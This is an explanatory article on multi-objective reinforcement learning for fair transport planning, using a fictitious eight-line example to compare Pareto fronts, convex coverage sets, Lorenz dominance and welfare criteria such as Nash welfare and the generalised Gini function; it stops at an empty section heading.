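# Learning a set of non-dominated policies in multi-objective reinforcement learning and choosing the fairness criterion after training

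## What does it mean to train many policies and choose fairness afterwards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with several kinds of reward at once, which may be goals such as speed and low cost, or the benefits that one decision brings to different groups of people. When the rewards stand for groups of people, someone has to judge what balance between them is fair. Researchers usually write this judgement into a formula and train the agent to maximise it. They can instead train a set of behaviours, each with a different balance between the groups, and leave the judgement until people can see what each behaviour would give each group.

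### A transport line as a decision problem

Planning a new transport line is a convenient example because a line that serves one neighbourhood well often bypasses another. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for this task that represents Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided Xi'an into a grid of 841 equal cells and Amsterdam into one of 1,645, then sorted the cells into between two and ten groups by average house price. The agent starts in one cell and extends the line by moving to a neighbouring cell in any of eight directions. A run, or episode, ends after 20 moves in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam.

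The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. After each action the agent receives a reward, and the sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*. Over many runs, the agent tries different actions and shifts its policy towards those that led to higher returns. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward usually reflects one specific objective, so maximising it need not take fairness into account. For a transport line, that objective might be the total number of trips the line makes possible. In Michailidis and colleagues' environment, the agent instead receives a separate number for each group, which is the additional percentage of that group's travel demand that the latest move satisfies.

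The formal name for such a problem is *multi-objective Markov decision process*, or MOMDP. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it by six parts:

- the possible states (for the transport line, the cell it has reached)
- the possible actions (the eight directions)
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another
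- the probability of starting in each state
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function that returns a vector, with one entry for each of two or more objectives

The *value vector* of a policy π is its expected return on each objective:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward vector after the first action, r₂ the one after the second, and so on, and E is the average over all random outcomes. In the transport environment, every run starts in the same cell, every move is deterministic and γ is 1, so the value vector of a fixed policy is the percentage of each group's demand that the finished line satisfies. In problems with more randomness, the value vector is an average over many runs, and it can be balanced although each run is lopsided.

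### Eight lines for three groups

Suppose training has produced eight candidate lines for a city with three groups. The figures below are fictitious, and each is a percentage of one group's travel demand.

| Line | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| F | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 4 |

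Line A is better than line B for groups 1 and 2 but worse for group 3, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which is better overall. But line H gives each group 4 per cent and line C gives each group 5, so nobody has a reason to build H. This is an example of *Pareto dominance*, in which one value vector is at least as high as another on every objective and higher on at least one. Line B also dominates H, since it matches H for group 3 and exceeds it for the other two groups. No line dominates any of the remaining seven, which form the *Pareto front*, the set of undominated vectors.

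The front matters because a planner can work it out before anyone has agreed on how to define overall benefit. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) considers every formula whose result rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. Any such formula scores H below C, so the planner can delete H without knowing which of them the city will adopt. Lines F and G look lopsided, but deleting them requires a judgement about fairness.

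### One policy or a set of policies

A *single-policy method* needs its criterion before training starts and returns one policy, trained to score as high as possible on that criterion. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) used this approach in *Smart Transportation Without Neurons* to plan metro lines for the same two cities. They wrote four reward functions. One counted all the travel demand that the new line captures, and another counted only the demand from the fifth of areas with the lowest house prices. The other two used milder and stronger versions of a formula that gives extra weight to worse-off groups. Each reward function needed separate training, which took 25,000 episodes with the simple table-based method they proposed and 448,000 with the neural-network method they compared it with.

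The lines differed, and so did the groups that benefited. Maximising total demand favoured areas with higher house prices, more so in Amsterdam than in Xi'an. The formulas that gave extra weight to worse-off groups spread the benefits more evenly but captured less demand overall. Training for the poorest fifth also helped other groups in Xi'an, but in Amsterdam, where the poorest areas cluster in the south-east, it mostly helped only that fifth. A council that ran only one of these trainings would not have seen these differences. Running all four lets it choose among four lines, but they cover only the criteria specified in advance, and adding another criterion requires another training.

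A *multi-policy method* starts without an exact criterion and returns a set of policies with their value vectors. Roijers and colleagues call this the decision support scenario and intend it for any preference that people find hard to quantify. One of their examples is a train line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. They split the work into three phases. In the learning phase the algorithm builds the set, in the selection phase the users inspect it and pick a policy, and in the execution phase they use that policy.

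The wording about choosing fairness afterwards is more recent and comes from the article in which Michailidis and colleagues presented their transport environment, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026. They contrast their method with a framework that Cimpean and co-workers proposed in 2023, which encodes six notions of fairness as objectives before training. They write that their own method predefines no specific notion and lets decision-makers "define their fairness criteria after training". That claim is slightly too strong, because they commit to equality in general before training begins by using an algorithm that looks for policies that pass a test called Lorenz dominance, which favours balanced distributions. Decision-makers then choose among the balanced trade-offs after training.

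### Fairness criteria as formulas

Researchers have no single definition of fairness in reinforcement learning. The definitions that Reuel and Ma survey range from formulas for social welfare to rules that forbid an agent to favour an action with a lower long-term reward over one with a higher reward. A rule about individual actions is hard to apply to a table like the one above, which records only what each group ends up with. The criteria that suit a choice after training are mostly *welfare functions*, which turn a value vector (v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) into one number so that people can rank the policies.

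The simplest criterion is the total, v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, but it lets a large gain for one party outweigh any neglect of another. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a policy that gives one user 10 and the other nothing has a higher total than a policy that gives each of them 4. The opposite extreme is the *max-min* criterion, which selects the policy that gives the worst-off party the most. It scores lines B and H equally because both leave their worst-off group with 4, although B is better for everyone else. A common fix is to break such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest.

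Between these extremes lies a family of formulas, the *p-means*. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define them for strictly positive values and for any p up to 1:

M(v, p) = [(v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies exactly as the total does. As p falls, low values get more weight, until at p = minus infinity only the minimum counts. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean is used there, which is the n-th root of the product v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ. This is *Nash welfare*, and since taking a root does not change the order, the product alone gives the same ranking. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, n / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ), which penalizes low values more than the product does. The α-fair utilities that Reuel and Ma report from computer networking, when summed over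 the parties, produce the same rankings as these means, with α equal to 1 − p.

The *generalised Gini welfare function* (GGF) takes a different route. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, trained single policies to maximise it. To compute it, sort the value vector from lowest to highest, so that v₍₁₎ belongs to the worst-off party, and take a weighted sum:

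GGF(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

The weights add up to 1. The function behaves like max-min when w₁ is close to 1 and like the total when the weights are nearly equal.

Siddique and colleagues chose this function because it meets their three requirements for a fair solution. *Efficiency* means that no other available policy dominates the solution. *Impartiality* means that parties with the same characteristics get the same treatment, so swapping the outcomes of two such parties leaves the score unchanged. *Equity* means that the score rises with every Pigou-Dalton transfer, which moves reward from a better-off to a worse-off party without widening the gap between them. For example, moving 2 points from group 1 to group 2 and another 2 from group 1 to group 3 turns line F, (11, 3, 2), into line B, (7, 5, 4). Any welfare function that meets the equity requirement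 must therefore rank B above F, although both have a total of 16.

*Priority weights* deliberately give up impartiality. They also form a weighted sum, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, but each weight belongs to a named group, regardless of where that group ranks. A city might choose them to make up for past neglect of one district. The next table applies all these criteria to the eight lines.

| Criterion | Calculation for three groups | Best line | Next best |
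|---|---|---|---|
| Total | v₁ + v₂ + v₃ | A (18) | D (17) |
| Nash product | v₁ × v₂ × v₃ | D (144) | B (140) |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + 1/v₃) | B (5.06) | C (5.00) |
| Max-min | lowest value | C (5) | B and H (4) |
| GGF, weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 × lowest + 0.3 × middle + 0.2 × highest | C (5.0) | B and D (4.9) |
| Priority to group 3 | 0.1v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.8v₃ | E (6.5) | D (5.9) |
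| Priority to group 1 | 0.8v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.1v₃ | G (9.8) | F (9.3) |

Six of the seven lines on the Pareto front come first under at least one criterion. The seventh, F, would come first with priority weights of (0.45, 0.05, 0.5), which nearly ignore group 2. Several margins are small. In a more random problem, the value vectors would be estimates, and an error of about one per cent could swap the ranks of B and C under the harmonic mean.

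The choice is also very sensitive to a formula's exact parameters. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can lead to a dramatically different policy, and this happens with the eight lines. Line A scores highest from p = 1 down to about 0.46, D from there to about −0.16, B to about −1.5, and C below that. A council that moves p from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore replaces A with D and cuts the share of group 1 from 10 per cent to 3. Changing the GGF's weights has a similar effect, since flatter weights of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) make A the winner rather than C. Most people could say whether they would accept the cut in group 1's share, though few could say in advance whether they believe in a p of 0.5 or of 0.4.

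The choice of units can also change which policy has the highest total. Suppose group 3 makes twice as many trips as each of the other groups, and the planners count trips instead of percentages. The column for group 3 then doubles relative to the others. A's total becomes 20, and D and E overtake it with 23 each. Every policy's Nash product also doubles, so D still has the highest product. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage of Nash welfare, because nobody has to tune the scales of the different rewards against each other.

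Priority weights reintroduce a problem that Fan and colleagues illustrate with a story about a delivery company. The company's agent maximises completed deliveries, and customers in some places complain that their service has become worse. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, the agent neglects others. The same happens with the eight lines. With equal weights, A scores highest, but it leaves group 3 with 2 per cent. If the weight of group 3 is raised to 0.8, E scores highest and group 1 gets 2 per cent instead.

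The word "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, causes a similar confusion because researchers use it for two different criteria. Siddique and colleagues cite Rawls for max-min, which protects whichever group ends up worst off. In their metro study, Michailidis and colleagues use the word for a reward that counts only the group that was poorest beforehand. If group 3 is the poorest group in the example, max-min selects C and the metro study's criterion selects E. A city that asks for a Rawlsian line should say which criterion it means.

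### What stays open after training

Multi-policy methods differ in how much of this choice they postpone. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) argue that single-policy methods cannot serve users whose preferences are unknown at training time. Their method fixes the GGF before training and leaves its weights open. Kim and colleagues fix the p-means and leave p open, producing a small set of policies that comes close to the best possible score for every p. A method that learns the whole Pareto front fixes only the principle that a gain for one group is good when no other group loses. Of these, only the whole front is sure to contain G, the line for a city that wants to put group 1 first.

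Postponing the choice lets one training effort yield several answers that people can defend. Councils that want to maximize overall benefit, protect the worst-off group or help group 3 can all choose from the same eight lines, and a newly elected council can choose again without new training. Roijers and colleagues argue that fixing weights in advance forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, especially for a committee whose members disagree. Hayes and colleagues add that writing the formula in advance gives too much responsibility to an engineer, who must guess both what the real decision-makers want and how the trained policy will respond to the weights, since doubling the reward for an objective does not necessarily double the result. For a water reservoir, where farmers downstream want stored water and residents on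 the shore fear floods, they recommend learning the set first and leaving the decision to a local council or government. Postponing the choice takes extra computation and experience, and a city whose law already prescribes the criterion may do better to train for it directly.

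## Which policies must be kept for which fairness criteria?

Before choosing a fairness criterion, a planner can delete policies that no criterion the city might adopt would need. How many policies the planner can delete depends on what the planner already knows about the criterion, for instance that it will treat all groups alike, and on whether the city may draw lots between policies or must commit to one. Hayes and colleagues recommend settling both points before choosing an algorithm, because they determine which set of policies the algorithm must learn.

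### Criteria that reward every improvement

The Pareto front always contains a policy with the highest possible score if the criterion satisfies a weak condition. The criterion must be *increasing*, meaning that the score never falls when some groups gain and none loses. Each policy outside the front is dominated by one on the front, which scores at least as high under an increasing criterion.

Roijers and colleagues distinguish a strict version of this assumption, under which every gain raises the score, from a weak one, under which a gain never lowers it. Max-min is increasing only in the weak sense, because a gain for a group that is not the worst off leaves the score unchanged. Under a weakly increasing criterion, a dominated policy can at most tie for the best score, so the planner can delete it without lowering that score.

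Each policy on the front is the best under some increasing criterion, so deleting any more policies requires a stronger assumption. Roijers and colleagues cite the Tchebycheff function as an example. It measures how far a policy falls short, for each group, of an ideal point that no policy reaches. It then multiplies each shortfall by a weight and scores the policy by the largest result, where smaller is better and a very small extra term breaks ties. If the ideal point for the eight lines is (13, 9, 8), line F falls short by 2, 6 and 6, so with weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6 its weighted shortfalls are all 1. Another line could beat F only by having a smaller shortfall for every group, and then it would dominate F. The same method works for any line on the front if each weight is one divided by that line's shortfall.

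This guarantee does not cover measures of the gap between groups. The simplest one is the highest value minus the lowest, which is 0 for both C and H although every group gets more from C. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) describes a family of such measures. They are weighted sums of the sorted values with weights that add up to zero, so giving every group one more point leaves the measure unchanged. Because C and H tie, a planner who wants the smallest gap can still choose C. But if C gave the groups (5, 5, 6), its gap would be 1, and the planner would choose H, which is no longer in the set. Roijers and colleagues note that if the criterion is not increasing and nothing else is known about it, no policy can safely be discarded.

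The usual remedy is to combine the gap with the level of reward, which the generalised Gini welfare function (GGF) already does. With weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), GGF equals the average minus a gap measure whose weights are about −0.167, 0.033 and 0.133. The gap measure is 0 for both C and H, so their GGF values equal their averages, 5 and 4, and C ranks higher.

The Pareto front is therefore the safe choice for a planner who knows almost nothing about the eventual criterion. But the front can become too large to learn, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. A planner who knows more about the criterion can keep a smaller set.

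### Weighted sums and the convex coverage set

Suppose the planner knows the criterion will be a weighted sum with one fixed weight per group, such as the total or the priority-weighted sum, but does not know the weights. Then it is enough to keep a *convex coverage set* (CCS). For every choice of weights, this set contains at least one policy with the highest weighted sum.

For the eight lines, the CCS consists of A, D, E, F and G. The earlier example weights select A, E, F and G, and D wins when nearly all the weight is on group 2. B and C don't win under any weights.

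This can be checked without trying every choice of weights. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines the *convex hull* as the policies that no weighted average of other policies dominates. A mix of 20 per cent A, 38 per cent F and 42 per cent E gives (7.02, 5.28, 4.10), which dominates B's (7, 5, 4). The weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums, so at least one of A, F and E must score above B whatever the weights. Similarly, a mix of 5/14 F and 9/14 E gives about (5.21, 5.57, 5.21), which dominates C's (5, 5, 5). The convex hull and the CCS differ only when policies tie, since a CCS needs only one of the best policies for each choice of weights.

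This is a problem for anyone interested in fairness, because the CCS contains G, which gives two of the groups 1 per cent each, but lacks C and B, the two lines on the front that do most for their worst-off group. A weighted sum counts each extra point for a group equally, however much that group already has, so it does not favour moderate lines. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a place rich in one mineral, a place rich in another, or a place with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two kinds of client, but if it has too little of each mineral, no choice of weights selects it.

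*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that whether a formula of this kind can find every Pareto-optimal policy depends on the formula and on the shape of the set of value vectors that the allowed policies can achieve. The formula here misses B and C because they lie in dents in the surface formed by the other lines. A planner can fill these dents by choosing among lines at random, but a planner who must pick one line needs another way to keep B and C.

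### Criteria that favour equality and the Lorenz set

The total, Nash welfare, the harmonic mean, max-min and the GGF are all increasing, symmetric (that is, impartial) and at least weakly inequality-averse, meaning that a Pigou-Dalton transfer never lowers the score. A transfer leaves the total unchanged, which is why *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts plain sums as efficient and impartial but generally not equitable. The total still meets the weak condition, so what follows applies to it too.

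A planner who expects a criterion of this kind can use a stronger filter than Pareto dominance. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, took it from the economics of income inequality. Sort a value vector from worst-off to best-off and write down the running totals:

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎)

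The first entry of a policy's *Lorenz vector* is what the worst-off group gets, the second is what the two worst-off groups get together, and so on up to the last, which is the total for all groups. One policy *Lorenz-dominates* another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. The policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates form the *Lorenz set*.

| Line | Sorted values | Lorenz vector | Pareto front | CCS | Lorenz set |
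|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 10 | 2, 8, 18 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 4, 5, 7 | 4, 9, 16 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 10, 15 | yes | no | yes |
| D | 3, 6, 8 | 3, 9, 17 | yes | yes | yes |
| E | 2, 7, 7 | 2, 9, 16 | yes | yes | no |
| F | 2, 3, 11 | 2, 5, 16 | yes | yes | no |
| G | 1, 1, 12 | 1, 2, 14 | yes | yes | no |
| H | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 8, 12 | no | no | no |

The Lorenz set is A, B, C and D. D Lorenz-dominates E because D's Lorenz vector is higher in the first and last entries and equal in the middle. A Lorenz-dominates F and G, and C Lorenz-dominates H.

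Running totals may look like an arbitrary thing to compare, but a theorem that Perny and colleagues take from earlier work by Chong explains the choice. It has two halves:

- If v Pareto-dominates v′, or if a Pigou-Dalton transfer turns v′ into v, then v Lorenz-dominates v′.
- If v Lorenz-dominates v′, then some sequence of Pigou-Dalton transfers and Pareto improvements turns v′ into v.

The first half is easy to see from the running totals. A transfer from a richer to a poorer group can only raise the combined share of the worst-off groups, and it leaves the overall total alone. (A transfer as large as the whole gap is an exception, since it merely swaps the two groups and leaves the Lorenz vector as it was.)

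The second half is more useful because it means that every deletion can be justified by transfers and improvements. For example, moving one point from group 3 to group 1 turns E's (2, 7, 7) into (3, 7, 6), and raising group 2 by one point then gives (3, 8, 6), which is line D. Anyone who accepts that the transfer was no loss and that the extra point was a gain must rank D at least as high as E. Perny and colleagues add that Lorenz dominance is the smallest transitive relation that respects both Pareto dominance and the transfer principle, so it deletes only what these two principles require.

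For every policy outside the Lorenz set, some policy inside the set Lorenz-dominates it, and a chain of transfers and improvements leads from the dominated policy to the dominating one. A criterion that is increasing, symmetric and inequality-averse never decreases along that chain, so the Lorenz set contains a best policy for every such criterion. This includes the p-means, since Fan and colleagues report that they satisfy the transfer principle for every p below 1. The lines that are best for the various values of p are exactly the four in the Lorenz set, and deleting any of them would leave some values of p without their best line.

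Economists have a closely related result for incomes. In 1983, Shorrocks compared income distributions by the average utility people get from them, assuming that utility rises with income and that each extra unit of income adds no more utility than the one before. One distribution does at least as well as another for every such utility function exactly when its running totals are at least as high at every point.

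### Why the GGF never selects line B

The GGF has a particularly simple connection to Lorenz vectors. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) and Siddique, Weng and Zimmer both describe it as a weighted sum of Lorenz components. For three groups, writing L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the entries of the Lorenz vector, the formula becomes:

GGF(v) = (w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + w₃L₃

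All three coefficients are positive because the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive and decreasing. A higher Lorenz vector therefore always means a higher score, so the winner must come from the Lorenz set. With weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the coefficients are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and line C scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 5, as before.

The reverse does not hold, as line B shows. It has the highest harmonic mean of all eight lines, but no GGF weights give it the highest score. The average of the Lorenz vectors of C and D is (4, 9.5, 16), while B's is (4, 9, 16). For any GGF weights, the average of C's and D's scores is therefore higher than B's score, so at least one of them scores higher than B. C and A each score highest with one of the sets of weights tried earlier, and D scores highest with weights such as (0.45, 0.34, 0.21).

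The same kind of dent keeps B out of the CCS, but here it occurs among the Lorenz vectors. Training a separate policy for every possible GGF would produce only A, C and D, so a city that later chose the harmonic mean would lack the line that is best by that criterion. Fixing the GGF in advance and leaving its weights open therefore postpones less of the choice than keeping the whole Lorenz set does.

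### What the Lorenz set leaves out

The Lorenz set is unsuitable for a city that wants to favour a particular group. If group 3 has priority, the best line is E, which the Lorenz filter deletes because it is worse than D when the groups' identities are ignored. The transfer from E towards D takes a point from group 3, so a council that puts that group first would not regard it as an improvement. The same applies to G if group 1 has priority. Priority weights need the CCS, and criteria such as Nash welfare need the Lorenz set. Only A and D belong to both sets, so a planner who wants to be able to use either kind of criterion has to keep the union of the two, which here contains all seven lines on the Pareto front.

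The Lorenz set also depends on the units of measurement. Sorting a value vector only makes sense if 5 for one group can be compared with 5 for another. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) attaches this condition to the link between Lorenz dominance and welfare functions, which holds when all utilities are comparable. The eight lines show how much this matters. If the planner counts trips instead of percentages, as in the earlier example, group 3's column doubles and the Lorenz vectors of the four lines become:

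- A: (4, 10, 20)
- B: (5, 12, 20)
- C: (5, 10, 20)
- D: (3, 11, 23)

Line B now Lorenz-dominates both A and C, so the Lorenz set shrinks to B and D. The Pareto front stays the same, because doubling a column doesn't change which line is better for that group. The CCS stays the same too, because halving the weight on group 3 cancels the change. A planner who filters by Lorenz dominance therefore makes a judgement about fairness by choosing the unit, before anyone has discussed a criterion.

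### What changes when the city can draw lots

So far the city has had to commit to one line. It could instead draw a policy at random at the start of each run. The value vector of this lottery is the average of the policies' value vectors, weighted by their probabilities, so the city can now achieve the averages used to test B and C.

If the criterion is a weighted sum, a lottery cannot beat the best single policy, because its score is the average of the scores of the policies in it. Under other criteria, a lottery can do better than any single policy. For example, no single policy gives the worst-off group more than C's 5, but drawing F with probability 5/14 and E with probability 9/14 gives the worst-off groups an average of 5.21 and group 2 an average of 5.57.

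Under this lottery, every group does better on average than with line C. Yet E and F are both outside the Lorenz set, so a planner who applied the Lorenz filter first would have discarded them. No lottery over the four remaining lines can match this result. Adding 1/3 of group 1's share to 2/3 of group 3's gives 4.67 for A and 5 for each of B, C and D, so this weighted average cannot exceed 5 under any lottery over these lines. The worst-off group's average share cannot exceed the weighted average, so it is also at most 5.

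Deleting unequal policies and then mixing the rest therefore gives a worse result than mixing first and then judging the equality of the mixtures. E and F are unfair to different groups, so mixing them in the right proportions cancels out the differences. The order also matters for criteria less extreme than max-min. With GGF weights of (0.9, 0.08, 0.02), the lottery over E and F scores 5.22, whereas lotteries over the Lorenz set reach at most 5.03.

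When lotteries are acceptable, the CCS is the set to keep. Roijers and colleagues explain why, following earlier work by Vamplew and co-workers. Mixing policies from the CCS can produce any point on the surface that stretches over them. No policy has a value vector above that surface, because it would then have the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, and the CCS already contains a policy at least as good for those weights. Every point below the surface has a mixture that dominates it. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that for stochastic policies, which choose at random, the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same. Every increasing criterion therefore has its optimum among the mixtures of CCS policies. Roijers and colleagues conclude that learners need a full Pareto coverage set only when the policies must be deterministic and the criterion may be non-linear.

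Some mixtures are poor choices. A lottery that draws G with probability 5/16 and E otherwise gives each group an average of 5.125, which is equal but worse for every group than the lottery over F and E. Roijers and colleagues advise mixing only neighbouring policies, for which the line between the value vectors lies on the surface, not beneath it.

Lotteries also remove the problem with line B and the GGF. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) studies recommender systems that can randomise the order in which they show items. The set of achievable outcomes is then convex, and every option that is not Lorenz-dominated is optimal for some GGF, if weights may be equal or zero. Once lotteries are available, B is no longer in the Lorenz set, because the lottery over E and F has the Lorenz vector (5.21, 10.43, 16), which dominates B's (4, 9, 16).

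The lottery is fair only on average, so whether a city should accept it remains open. A transport line gets built once, so the city ends up with either E or F, and each leaves one group with 2 per cent. Fairness within a single run has to be considered separately. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as a case where flipping a coin may be inappropriate.

In long-running problems, alternating between rewards can replace the lottery. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) is worth (10, 10). Alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives and involves no chance. Alternation requires a policy that depends on the time step, so a planner who only considers policies that always act the same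 way in the same state will miss it and keep the (1, 1) policy as Pareto-optimal.

### Does the convex coverage set suffice for the GGF?

The distinction between single policies and lotteries matters for a recent proposition by Siddique, Li and Cao, which states that for any concave, piecewise-linear welfare function, such as the GGF, the CCS contains a policy that scores at least as high as every other policy. If this were true for deterministic policies, a planner could find the best policy for every GGF by learning only the CCS, which is often much smaller than the Pareto front.

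The eight lines show that it is false for deterministic policies. With weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), line C scores 5.0, while D, the best line in the CCS, scores 4.9. The difference grows as the weights emphasize the worst-off group more. With (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), C still scores 5.0 and D falls to 3.7.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The GGF pairs the largest weight with the smallest value, which gives the lowest sum of any assignment of the weights to the groups. The GGF is therefore the minimum of several ordinary weighted sums, one for each assignment. Siddique and colleagues correctly observe that for each assignment, the CCS contains a policy that is best for it, but they then conclude that one policy in the CCS is best for the minimum. This doesn't follow, because the best policy can differ between assignments. Three groups allow six assignments of the weights (0.5, 0.3,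 0.2), and under each of them, A or D scores more than C, which always scores 5. But the GGF is a policy's lowest score across the six assignments, which is 4.8 for A, 4.9 for D and 5 for C.

The claim holds if lotteries are allowed. The value vectors of all possible lotteries form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Because the GGF is concave, the vectors that would score higher than the best lottery also form a convex set, and the two sets do not overlap. A flat surface, called a supporting hyperplane, can therefore separate them. The direction it faces gives a weight for each group, and the best lottery also has the highest weighted sum under those weights. That lottery must then be a mixture of policies that all share the highest weighted sum, and the CCS contains the policies needed for such a mixture.

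For GGF weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best lottery draws A with probability 3/11 and D with probability 8/11. It gives the groups an average of (4.91, 7.45, 4.91) and scores 5.42, well above C. The supporting hyperplane corresponds to weights of about (0.33, 0.20, 0.47), under which A and D tie at 5.42 and all others score less. The CCS contains both A and D, but neither has a GGF score close to 5.42 on its own.

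The proposition therefore holds if the policies include randomised ones and the CCS includes the mixtures that tie for first place, but not if the city must pick one policy from a finite list of deterministic ones. Elsewhere in the article, Siddique and colleagues illustrate how mixing deterministic policies from the CCS can give fairer results than any one of them. They also list as a limitation that linear weights may miss the concave regions of the Pareto front, where B and C lie. A planner who needs a single deterministic line and expects to use the GGF should keep the Lorenz set.

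### A dial between stricter and looser filters

The Lorenz set and the Pareto front can differ greatly, and a planner may want something in between. Michailidis and colleagues propose *λ-Lorenz dominance*, which has a dial λ that runs from 0 to 1. Let σ(v) be the value vector sorted from lowest to highest. Then v λ-Lorenz-dominates v′ if

λσ(v) + (1 − λ)L(v) Pareto-dominates λσ(v′) + (1 − λ)L(v′).

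The relation compares policies by their running totals at λ = 0, which is ordinary Lorenz dominance, by their sorted values at λ = 1, and by a blend of the two vectors in between. At λ = 0.5, for example, the blend is (3, 7.5, 12.5) for D and (2, 8, 11.5) for E. E now has the higher middle entry, so D no longer dominates it.

Michailidis and colleagues prove that the sets are nested, so raising λ can add policies to the set but never removes any. Every set contains the Lorenz set and is contained in the Pareto front. The proof first shows that dominance at any λ implies ordinary Lorenz dominance. The blend for a smaller λ is a weighted average of the blend for a larger λ and the Lorenz vector, so a policy that dominates another on both also dominates it on their average. Any policy removed at one λ is therefore also removed at every lower λ.

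For the eight lines, the dial has only three effective settings:

| λ | Lines in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D |
| above 0, up to 2/3 | A, B, C, D, E |
| above 2/3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |

E returns to the set as soon as λ rises above 0, because it ties with B and D on the second Lorenz entry and any weight on the sorted values breaks these ties in its favour. F and G return once λ exceeds 2/3, when their last entries (16 − 5λ for F and 14 − 2λ for G) overtake A's (18 − 8λ). A small change in λ can therefore change the set or have no effect, and a planner can't tell which from the value of λ alone.

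With two groups, a fairness criterion can give one weight to the worse-off group and another to the better-off group. The set for a given λ is guaranteed to contain the best policy under that criterion as long as the worse-off group's weight is at least 1 − λ times the better-off group's. At λ = 0, the guarantee requires the worse-off group to count at least as much as the better-off group, and at λ = 0.5, at least half as much.

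At λ = 1 the example gives the whole Pareto front, but this is not true in general. Michailidis and colleagues compare the vectors (4, 2) and (1, 3). Neither Pareto-dominates the other, because group 1 does better with (4, 2) and group 2 with (1, 3). Sorted, they become (2, 4) and (1, 3), so the relation removes (1, 3). A city that gave group 1 a weight of 0.1 and group 2 a weight of 0.9 would have preferred (1, 3), which scores 2.8 against 2.2 for (4, 2). The loosest setting, λ = 1, therefore drops the preference for equality but still only serves criteria that treat the groups alike. A planner who may want to favour a named group should use the Pareto front or the CCS.

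Even the strictest setting, λ = 0, can keep a policy that gives one group nothing. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8, 0) and (3, 4), whose Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 7). Neither dominates the other, so both policies stay in the Lorenz set. The last entry of a Lorenz vector is the total, so a policy with a higher total than all others can't be Lorenz-dominated, however unequal it is. If line G gave group 1 a share of 17 per cent instead of 12, its total would be 19 and it would join the Lorenz set, with groups 2 and 3 still at 1 per cent each. Because λ is already 0, it can't be lowered to remove such a line, and a city that wants to rule it out has to add its own requirement, such as a minimum share for every group.

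## How large do these sets become?

The eight lines fit in one table, but most planning problems have far more candidates. In the Xi'an environment, 20 moves in eight directions allow up to 8²⁰ sequences, or about a billion billion. Many candidates are dominated and can be discarded, but in some problems the number of undominated policies still doubles with every decision. Nobody can inspect a set that large, so a planner needs a smaller one that approximates it.

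### A front that the Lorenz filter shrinks to two

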